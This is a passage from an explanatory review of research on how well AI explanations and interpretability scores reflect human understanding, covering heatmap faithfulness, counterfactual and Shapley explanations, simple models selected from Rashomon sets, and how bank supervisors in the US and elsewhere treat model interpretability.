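Testing whether faithfulness helps people requires explanations that are wrong by a known amount. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used artificially generated wavy lines, each 200 points long. Every line contained either a peak (class A) or a dip (class B), 30 points wide and randomly placed among random ups and downs of similar size. Participants saw each line with a heatmap that supposedly showed which part an AI had used to classify it. The AI was simulated and always used the peak or dip, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct heatmap looked like.

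Prior knowledge couldn't help participants with this task. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out that peaks meant A and dips meant B.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, did 20 practice rounds with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines without feedback. This task is called forward simulation, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. One group saw fully correct heatmaps. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the true region.

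| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Lowering correctness from 85% to 70% reduced accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. Lowering it from 70% to 55% reduced accuracy by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

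Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness. The results also fit a steady decline that stops when people are close to guessing, since the first two drops in accuracy were about the same size and accuracy at 70% correctness was already near chance.

Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, while many others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name the right pattern afterwards. Nine named a wrong one and two named none, although shapes like these are hard to describe.

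If a regulator accepted any explanation that was at least 70% correct, it would approve heatmaps that, in this task, left people barely better than guessing. A developer who raised correctness from 55% to 70% could report a large improvement that made no detectable difference to users. A pass mark of 85% would be safer, but the experiment can't show whether it would be high enough. Even at 100% correctness, more than half of the participants got fewer than 16 lines right. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject an explanation, but passing the threshold doesn't establish that people understand the model.

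A regulator couldn't copy these percentages into a rule for credit models either. They measure overlap with a known correct answer, which a lender doesn't have for a real neural network. The lender would have to use something like the deletion score, and Baer and colleagues note that the two kinds of score can conflict for the same explanation. Their heatmaps also had only one kind of error, a sideways shift. Every participant saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a 55% correct explanation is worse than none.

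Earlier studies were less able to isolate the effect of correctness. In one by Colin and colleagues, as described by Baer and colleagues, people used heatmaps on images to predict a model's output. The study found no clear link between the heatmaps' correctness scores and the accuracy of people's predictions, and on some datasets people did worse with the heatmaps that scored higher. But the heatmaps came from different methods, so they also differed in complexity and appearance.

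### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant may get a counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved you if you had missed one payment instead of three". In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven common scores for such explanations with people's ratings.

| Score | What it measures |
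|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many inputs change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to the five most similar training cases |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed inputs are to one another |
| Oracle score | The probability that one model gives the new answer, multiplied by the probability from a second model |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the predicted class |
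| Completeness | How much of the importance of the five most important inputs belongs to inputs that change |

The explanations came from models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven obesity levels a person had, and whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers chose 85 explanations that varied widely on the seven scores. Each of the 167 online participants rated 12 explanations on five questions, including whether it was understandable, plausible and satisfying. The answers to the five questions were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into one quality rating.

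Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1. Some correlations were much stronger within single datasets. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. In the obesity dataset, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively, from 0.37 to 0.52. In the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

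Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity. That holds only if they reversed their answer scale, on which 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", before calculating the correlations. They don't report doing so, and without a reversal the preferences would be the opposite. Either way, diversity had a negative correlation in one dataset and a positive one in another, so a regulator couldn't use it as a general sign of quality.

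Combining the scores didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each on explanations it hadn't been fitted to. They measured success with R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average rating and negative for one that does worse. Linear models had an average R² of −1.25. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did best, with an average of −0.47.

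In the paper's detailed example, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest reached 0.33 using three scores. Adding more scores made the predictions worse. Even the 0.33 is probably inflated, because it is the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large correlations, of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough, because a good substitute for human judgement should correlate strongly with it. That is reasonable for a score meant to replace user studies. But individual participants' ratings agreed little with one another, which limits how well any score could predict them.

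### An audit of Shapley explanations in fraud and credit decisions

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied Shapley values, a popular kind of feature attribution. An input's Shapley value is how much adding it changes the model's output, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. Inputs not yet added need stand-in values, and the researchers compared eight ways of choosing them.

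The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a real set of card payments and four public datasets on maternal health, consumer credit, income and home-equity loans. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually a chart of the four most important inputs, with a short written reason for each. Some cases had no explanation, for comparison. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated any explanation as clear or confusing.

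The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds were 50% higher. Accuracy and confidence are compared with cases without an explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation. A neural network estimated the Shapley values to save time, and the last column shows how often the input it ranked as most important matched the top input from a slower reference calculation.

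| Stand-in for a missing input | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence | Top input matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 90% |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 83% |
| A random value within a fixed range | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 86% |
| Values taken together from past cases | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Values taken separately from past cases | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 82% |
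| Values from similar past cases | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 63% |
| Values from a case altered to get a target output | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 53% |
| Values from past cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 90% |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The highest accuracy estimate, 1.19, has a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, so a useful benefit remains possible. Explanations also didn't save time on typical cases, where reviews took 0% to 16% longer.

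Clarity and confidence varied more. People found the explanations clearest when the stand-in values came separately from past cases, and most confusing when the stand-in was zero. Three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about 50% to 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, or relying too much on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but direct evidence would have to show that people followed the model more often when it was wrong.

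The researchers also tested whether the scores for individual explanations predicted clarity and confidence. None of the standard scores was positively associated with either, and sparsity was negatively associated with confidence. The researchers take this as evidence against the common assumption that explanations with fewer important inputs are easier to understand.

There are two reasons to be careful with that result. First, the screen always showed the top four inputs, so a sparser explanation concentrated more of the credit in some bars but didn't give people fewer bars to read. Second, the sparsity score is lower for sparser explanations, and the researchers don't say whether they reversed it for this analysis. If they didn't, the negative association would mean that people were more confident with sparser explanations. The comparison between versions somewhat supports the researchers'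 interpretation, because the version that used similar past cases was the least sparse on average and raised confidence the most.

### Empty explanations and the problem with ratings

People can be satisfied with an uninformative explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. During practice, everyone saw the right answers from an online calculator. One group also got useful explanations, another got "placebic" explanations that contained no new information, and a third got no explanations.

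In the test that followed, participants given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given empty ones, but their advantage over those given none was not significant (p = 0.07). They earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. Empty explanations were no better than no explanation on either measure. Yet participants rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

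*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study that the same researchers describe as work in progress, used chess puzzles. One useful explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and its empty counterpart was "This move is the most advantageous". The researchers conclude that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. They also cite work by Eiband and colleagues on a nutrition app, in which empty explanations increased trust about as much as real ones.

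Baer and colleagues found a similar problem with people's judgements of their own understanding. When heatmaps were only 55% correct, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% when heatmaps were fully correct. Participants' ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly had almost no correlation otherwise.

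This weakens the case against the scores. If ratings are a poor measure of understanding, a score that fails to predict ratings may still predict understanding. Let a be the correlation between a score and people's ratings, and b the correlation between ratings and understanding. The correlation between the score and understanding must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

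In Liedeker and colleagues' study, a was at most 0.1 for six of the seven scores. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, b averaged at most 0.24. If both figures applied to the same explanations, the correlation between score and understanding could be almost anything, from −0.94 to 0.99.

The counterfactual study is good evidence that the scores don't predict what people like, but weak evidence about what they understand. The same is true of the clarity and confidence results in the Shapley audit. That audit's accuracy results are more relevant to a bank, but they measure whether people made the right decision, not whether they understood the model. Baer and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence here about understanding, and correctness did matter there, though unevenly.

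### Catching wrong explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues still recommend the scores as debugging tools, and Baer and colleagues say their results don't make the scores worthless. The best argument for keeping them is that people are bad at noticing when an explanation is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that someone who sees a surprising explanation can't tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty.

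Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants because of their postcode, but the explanation gives missed payments as the reason. Loan officers and applicants would probably find the explanation clear and convincing. A deletion test could show that it is wrong, because removing missed payments from the input would not change the decision.

The Shapley audit may contain a real example. The two versions that raised participants' confidence the most also had the lowest rates of matching the reference calculation's top input, at 63% and 53%. With only eight versions, this may be a coincidence, and the version that used average values raised confidence nearly as much with an 83% match. Still, participants gained confidence from explanations that often put the wrong input at the top, and comparing the estimates with the reference calculation revealed this problem without any participants.

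A supervisor could therefore ask for faithfulness scores to check for errors and require separate evidence that people understand the explanations. Sparsity is much less useful for catching errors, because false explanations can be as short as true ones, as they were in Pando.

### A score that did agree with people

SemanticLens, a tool for examining the inside of neural networks, shows that a computed score can match human judgements. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, wanted to measure how easily a person can see what a neuron in an image model responds to. They collect the image patches that activate the neuron most and feed them to a second model, such as CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers so that images with similar meanings get similar lists. For n images with lists v₁ to vₙ, the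 neuron's clarity is the average similarity between pairs:

clarity = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A neuron that responds only to dogs' ears would score high, and one that responds to ears, wheels and printed text would score low.

Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people on Mechanical Turk to judge such sets of images, with separate studies for clarity, for the similarity of two neurons' concepts, and for whether one neuron mixed several concepts. The computed scores correlated with people's judgements at above 0.74, far higher than most of the counterfactual scores did. When the task was to pick the odd one out of three concepts, the scores often did better than the participants, though the researchers note that these workers may have been rushing to earn more.

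The score probably did better partly because it measured almost the same thing the participants judged, which was whether a set of pictures has a common theme. CLIP was also trained on images with human-written captions, so it reflects some of what people see in a picture. The deletion, stability and sparsity scores contain no such information about the reader.

Dreyer and colleagues then used the scores to compare networks and training methods without running a new user study each time. This is fair because people's judgements have confirmed the scores, as long as the claim is about how clear the pictures are, not about what the network uses the neuron for. For example, one network they examined used a palm tree neuron to help identify oxen.

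## Choosing between models with an interpretability proxy

Dreyer and colleagues scored existing networks. A developer can also use a score earlier, to decide which of many candidate models to keep. The lender may have chosen its twelve-rule model this way, and how it chose affects what the number twelve is evidence of.

### Penalties, limits and trade-off curves

Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and C(f) its complexity, such as its number of rules. A penalty adds complexity to the error at an exchange rate λ, which the developer sets:

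choose f to minimise L(f) + λ × C(f)

(The two-part code described earlier is a penalty of this kind, with both terms in bits and λ equal to 1.) A hard limit excludes every model above a fixed size k:

choose f to minimise L(f), subject to C(f) ≤ k

With a trade-off curve, the developer finds the most accurate model of each size, plots error against size, and picks a point on the curve. One way to pick is to take the simplest model whose error is within a tolerance ε of that of the best model, f*:

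choose f to minimise C(f), subject to L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Suppose the lender has four candidates.

| Rules | Error | Error plus 0.2 points per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0% | 9.8 |
| 12 | 7.9% | 10.3 |
| 20 | 7.2% | 11.2 |
| 40 | 6.9% | 14.9 |

A penalty of 0.2 percentage points per rule selects the model with 4 rules, and a limit of 12 rules selects the one with 12. A tolerance of 0.5 points above the lowest error selects the one with 20, whose error is 0.3 points above the lowest.

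The choice depends on the settings, and a penalty of 0.1 points would also select the 12-rule model. But a penalty can't always reproduce the effect of a limit. If the 12-rule model had an error of 8.3%, a limit of 12 rules would still select it, but no value of λ would, because any λ low enough to favour it over the 4-rule model would favour the 20-rule model even more.

The whole table is better evidence than the row the lender picked, because a supervisor who sees only the chosen model can't tell what difference a few more or fewer rules would have made.

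### Why a simple model often exists for tabular data

The tolerance rule helps only if some simple model is accurate enough to qualify. The qualifying models make up the Rashomon set, which *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes as

R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film that gives four accounts of the same murder. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the lender's set contains the models with 12, 20 and 40 rules.

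Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for most data in rows and columns with noisy outcomes, the set of models with near-best accuracy is large enough to include a simple one, so developers don't have to give up accuracy for interpretability. The main example in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is a loan-default dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, boosted trees (the sum of many small decision trees) 72.3%, and logistic regression 73.1%. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%.

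The theory behind this has two parts. The first is geometric and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, meaning that the two make similar predictions. If we fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set, each ball contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

The second part explains why the set tends to be large. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the set's size to randomness in the outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one loses a job. A complex model fitted to such data fits random quirks of the training sample and does worse on new cases. The analyst notices this and moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform close to the best.

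Credit scorers saw that simpler models could match more complex ones long before the theory was developed. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO) and found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well. His scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

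The models Rudin counts as "simple" include generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and decision trees optimised by modern algorithms. Plain linear models and trees from the 1984 program CART are often less accurate than these.

The models in a Rashomon set can also rely on different features. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature, the share of revolving credit in use. This raised the loss of logistic regression by 23% but did not change the loss of another accurate model, a two-layer additive one. Someone who understands the chosen model therefore knows how it makes predictions, but may learn little from it about why people default.

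### Where the argument stops

Rudin restricts the argument to noisy outcomes. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so noise gives the analyst little reason to choose a simpler model, and large neural networks dominate work on images and language. However, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that some vision networks designed to be interpretable were as accurate as unconstrained ones.

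Recent results also challenge the claim for tabular data. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems, and could not. Since then, tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many other tables, have done well on benchmarks. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites the TabArena benchmark, in which one of these models, TabPFN-2.5, substantially outperformed tuned tree-based models.

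These averages mix tables with different amounts of noise, so they aren't conclusive for credit data. But they matter for any rule based on a tolerance, because the Rashomon set depends on the best model available. If a new network cut the lender's lowest error from 6.9% to 4.9%, none of the four rule lists would be within a percentage point of it, even though they would be as readable as before.

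Simple models can also miss features that matter only in combination, because many methods first discard features that predict little by themselves. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a method that searches for pairs of such features while capping the number of components in the model. The method was tested on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial, using AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk. It came within 1.4 points of tuned boosted trees with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components, but did worse when three or more features had to combine.

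The Rashomon argument is a good reason to expect an accurate simple model for loan data, but it doesn't guarantee one. Rudin and colleagues recommend training complex models first to get a baseline, then trying to match that baseline with a simple model. A supervisor could ask for the same comparison from a lender that says it needs a complex model.

### What simpler models gave up in a large benchmark

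In their January 2026 benchmark, Billa et al. tested nine interpretable methods for regression (predicting a number) on 137 real datasets and seven for yes/no classification on another 79. Billa et al. compared complexity only within a family of models because they saw no objective way to weigh a coefficient against a tree node.

Among linear models, Billa et al. compared ordinary regression with LASSO, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LASSO used fewer coefficients without a significant loss of accuracy. Among trees, an algorithm called GOSDT, which searches for the best sparse tree, produced much smaller trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate. GOSDT took about a hundred times longer to train, and Billa et al. call this extra computing time an "interpretability tax".

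Performance dropped more when simplifying meant switching to a different model family. In regression, plain linear models did clearly worse than symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, a type of generalised additive model. They also did worse than LASSO with squared features and products of features, which needed many more terms. In classification, most methods performed too similarly to rank clearly, which fits Rudin's argument, although explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the rest.

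The results are rankings and significance tests, so they don't give a single figure for the performance lost by using a simpler model. They also can't show how much worse interpretable models perform than black-box ones, since the benchmark included only methods that Billa et al. class as interpretable. Even the standard trees were limited to six levels, so the comparison with GOSDT shows the loss in performance from making a small tree smaller.

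In the benchmark, the symbolic regression program produces formulas of different sizes and picks one using a score that penalises complexity. On large datasets it kept picking very short formulas and fell behind other methods. Tripling the training time on ten of these datasets made almost no difference. Billa et al. think the selection rule was too strict, because large datasets could have supported longer formulas.

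### Clarity: sparse explanations with the wrong concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts which named concepts apply to an input, then uses only those concepts to predict the output. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might be "black wing" and "hooked bill", and the output might be the species. Developers often make such models sparse so that a person has only a few concepts to read.

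Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, tested whether the concepts are the right ones. Their score combines sparsity S (the share of concepts that are inactive), precision P (the share of active concepts that human labellers also marked as present) and accuracy A:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

The score is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls it down even if the others are high. The table shows three models on a set of bird photographs with 312 concepts. The matching models detect concepts by comparing each photograph with each concept's name, while the trained model learned to detect them from human labels.

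| Model | Accuracy | Active concepts per picture | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, less sparse | 83.2% | about 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Matching, very sparse | 68.8% | about 8 | 18% | 0.37 |
| Trained on labels | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model relied mostly on concepts that weren't in the picture. Panousis and Marcos call this the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability. A model that is free to use "red bill" as a general-purpose signal can predict better, but the label no longer means that the picture shows a red bill. A limit on the number of concepts would not have caught the problem, because the very sparse model had the fewest active concepts of the three and more than four-fifths of them were wrong.

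Strict limits on the number of concepts reduced accuracy. Keeping only the four strongest concepts from a detector trained on labels raised precision to 80% but lowered accuracy to 23%. With 64 concepts, precision was 38% and accuracy was 71%.

For the human check, 50 people each saw 30 pictures with the concepts a model had used, and rated how likely the model was to be right. The pictures came from a pool of 100, each paired with eight models. Panousis and Marcos averaged the ratings for each model and called the result trust. Trust had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity, 0.94 with precision alone, and 0.63 with sparsity alone. The correlation with sparsity was not statistically significant.

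The 0.97 correlation is weaker support than it appears. Only eight models were tested, and those trained on labels scored far higher than the matching models on both trust and Clarity, so the gap between the two groups may explain much of the correlation. Leaving sparsity out of the score gave the same correlation. Trust also differs from understanding, because confidently accepting a wrong prediction raised the average trust score as much as confidently accepting a correct one.

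Measuring clarity also requires human labels for every concept in every test case. A lender could produce these labels for a concept such as "irregular income", but it would have to pay people to label the cases.

### Deploying the surrogate itself

A surrogate is a simple model built to behave like a complex one. Developers usually deploy the complex model and offer the surrogate as an explanation. *When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) proposes deploying the surrogate instead.

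They started with boosted trees that predict how many claims a motor-insurance customer will make. For each feature, such as the car's power, they calculated the trees' average prediction at every value, then grouped values with similar predictions. They chose the number of groups k to minimise

Σ w × (z − z̃)² + λ log k

Here z is the average prediction at one value of the feature, z̃ is the average for its group, and w is the share of customers with that value. Because of the logarithm, going from one group to two increases the penalty as much as going from seven to fourteen. Finally, they fitted a generalised linear model, a standard tool in insurance pricing, to the grouped features and the customers' actual claims.

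On six insurance portfolios, the new model's error was on average 0.64% higher than the boosted trees' error, and 1.80% higher in the worst case. The new model reproduced about 90% of the variation in the trees' predictions.

The missing 10% would make the new model a partly unfaithful explanation of the boosted trees. But if the insurer sets prices with the new model instead, its coefficients are the actual reasons for those prices, and the relevant test is how well it predicts claims. On one portfolio, the new model reproduced only 78% of the variation in the trees' predictions, which is poor for an explanation, but its error in predicting claims was less than 1% higher than the trees' error.

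Rudin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. A trained model always gives the same output for the same input, so its predictions contain no noise, and a simple model that imitates it will usually lose some accuracy. Real claims are noisy, so a simple model fitted to them may lose very little. In the insurance study, a small tree and a linear model fitted to the boosted trees' predictions had errors 1.97% and 4.79% higher than the boosted trees did. That fits the theory, although the winning model also had the benefit of the grouped features.

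### How the count can fall while the reader's work does not

Choosing models by a count favours those that are easy to read, but it also favours those whose complexity the count leaves out. Suppose each of the lender's twelve rules refuses applicants for a single reason. The lender then defines "credit concern" as any of the first six reasons and "affordability concern" as any of the other six. The model now has two rules and makes the same decision on every applicant, but a reader still has to check twelve reasons and must also look up two definitions. In the alien experiments, each new definition slowed people down more than an extra line did.

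Compound features also appear in models that nobody designed to mislead. Krishnamoorthy's method can multiply two features, or subtract one from the other, and count the result as a single component. A coefficient on "income × months in job" is one item in the budget, but its effect can't be read from either feature alone. In the insurance study, one portfolio's final formula has eleven coefficients and a constant, and one coefficient applies to six combinations of region and annual driving limit. The same model has 96 rows when written as a decision table.

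Complexity can also move into the steps before the model. In one example, Henckaerts and colleagues sorted 41 makes of car into 11 groups. Anyone can list the makes in each group, but the reason for the grouping is in the boosted trees. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) goes further by replacing the last step of a tabular foundation model with a weighted average of past outcomes. On 55 datasets, the resulting model's accuracy was within 0.2% of that of TabICL, an existing model. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted towards a decision and by how much, but not why the network treats those borrowers as similar to the applicant.

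This can happen without anyone cheating. The matching models in the Clarity study used the wrong concepts because training rewarded accuracy and sparsity, and neither depends on whether a concept is present. When a large Rashomon set contains thousands of equally accurate models, a developer who picks the one with the lowest count is more likely to get a misleading count, much as a writer can improve a readability score by chopping up sentences.

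### Letting people choose between the models

Human-in-the-loop selection replaces the count with measurements of people's performance. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that starts by training many different models and keeping those above an accuracy threshold. People are then timed as they predict one model's outputs. A statistical model uses these times to estimate how long people would need for similar, untested models, and picks the next one to test, choosing one whose estimate is promising or uncertain. The method finally selects the tested model whose outputs people predicted fastest.

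The simulations used one proxy in place of the true human score and optimised another. The proxies included the number of nodes in a tree and the average length of the path to a decision. The best model by one proxy could rank far lower by another. Measuring the stand-in score on a few cases selected better models than calculating a different proxy exactly. In the experiments with people, the preferred models tended to match different proxies on different datasets, which is evidence against using a single complexity measure for every purpose.

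This makes packed rules less attractive, because readers need time to look up definitions. However, the remedy takes a lot of people's time. If ten people each spend 30 seconds on 20 cases, testing one model takes 100 minutes of their combined time. Testing 100 candidates would take about 167 hours, and even a search that needed only ten tests would take about 17 hours.

Rudin and colleagues describe a less demanding option, in which experts browse the Rashomon set with interactive software and pick a model that fits what they know. One such set contains 1,365 small decision trees for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Computing a set typically takes minutes, but the experts then choose by judgement, and nobody measures whether they understand the model they picked.

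Response time is also a proxy for interpretability, since people might simulate a model quickly and still miss its mistakes, as participants did with the apartment prices. The participants in the 2018 experiments were machine-learning researchers, so a lender would need to repeat the test with its own loan officers. If the lender compares many models in a small test, the one with the fastest responses may win partly by luck, so the lender should time it again with new participants.

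## What supervisors, laws and technical standards now ask for

A lender could report that its loan officers correctly predict its model's decisions in 30 seconds, or just that the model has twelve rules. The value of either figure as evidence depends on what the lender's supervisor and the law require. US banking guidance mentions interpretability measures but requires little of them. EU law requires more, mostly explanations that particular people can use.

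### What US bank supervisors allow

In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. Bankers know the old guidance as SR 11-7 and the new as SR 26-2.

Under the new guidance, complexity adds to what the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call a model's inherent risk, as do the number of assumptions behind it and the poor quality of its inputs. But the overall risk also depends on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business relies on its output. A twelve-rule model that decides every mortgage application may need closer review than a neural network that sorts internal email. A low rule count could reduce the lender's estimate of inherent risk, but it doesn't change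 the model's materiality.

The phrase "interpretability measures" appears in the guidance on conceptual soundness, or whether a model's design makes sense. A reviewer can often check this by examining the theory behind the model. When an algorithm has fitted the model to past loans, there may be little theory to examine, so the agencies suggest that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

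This equally allows a rule count, Shapley values or the results of a forward-simulation test, because the agencies don't define "measures". The word could mean either numbers or the steps a bank takes to make a model easier to interpret. The agencies also don't name a preferred measure or set a threshold.

The agencies expect reviewers to examine the quality of the evidence as well as its extent. They also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. Such an expert could reasonably ask why a model with twelve rules should count as interpretable if one of them uses a stability index with two hundred inputs.

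The guidance has little legal force. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it. They can still act if a bank breaks the law or if its poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices. The lender therefore doesn't have to report the count, and reporting a low one gives it no legal protection.

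Earlier guidance included a more specific test. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe a 2021 OCC handbook that defined explainability as how far a bank's staff could reasonably understand an AI system's decision process and results. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that handbook, along with 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures but, unlike the handbook, doesn't specify whose understanding they should reflect.

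### Generative AI and the OCC's new framework

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems under its own risk management. A lender that uses a language model to assess applications therefore can't rely on the sentence about interpretability measures in SR 26-2.

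In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk and banks' use of AI. Two weeks later, the vice chair for supervision asked in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) which parts of model risk management should apply to AI. The OCC's list of *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, doesn't include that request.

The OCC issued a framework for its own examiners in November. It covers "super intelligence", a 2026 executive order's term for what federal documents had called artificial intelligence, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) lets examiners base a system's risk class on the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has, and how closely people oversee it, instead of on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be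 riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

A simple model can still be unsafe. If the lender lets a software agent apply the twelve rules and refuse applicants without a loan officer, the rules are as readable as before, but nobody reads them before a refusal goes out.

Explainability is still one of nine factors that a bank may consider when it assesses a use of AI under the framework, along with others such as whether the bank can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The framework does warn that complexity and opacity may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice that it has broken the law.

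### Guidance in other countries

Few financial authorities have written detailed guidance on models. In a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries. Only a couple explicitly mentioned explainability, but all contained requirements that a bank would struggle to meet with a model it didn't understand.

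| Country and date | A requirement that depends on understanding |
|---|---|
| US, 2011 (since replaced) | Business staff should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs don't seem to make sense |
| Japan, 2021 | Validation of a vendor's model may have to rely on the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates, 2022 | A bank must treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand the model |
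| UK, 2023 | Users and other stakeholders should understand a model's merits and limitations |
| Canada, 2023 draft | Validators should ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model |

These requirements concern people's understanding, so a complexity measure could provide only indirect evidence that they have been met. The British guidance also counts a lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex. If the lender rates its model's complexity as low partly because staff find the model easy to explain, it can't use that rating as independent evidence that the model is explainable.

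The requirements are also stricter for riskier models, and complexity is one factor in the risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note the irony that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

Compliance is even harder when a vendor supplies the model. In a UK survey that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. A vendor could tell the lender that the model has twelve rules but keep the formula behind the stability index secret. The old US guidance suggested that banks in this position rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which tests how the outputs change when the inputs do. The lender would learn more about the stability index from those tests than from the number of rules.

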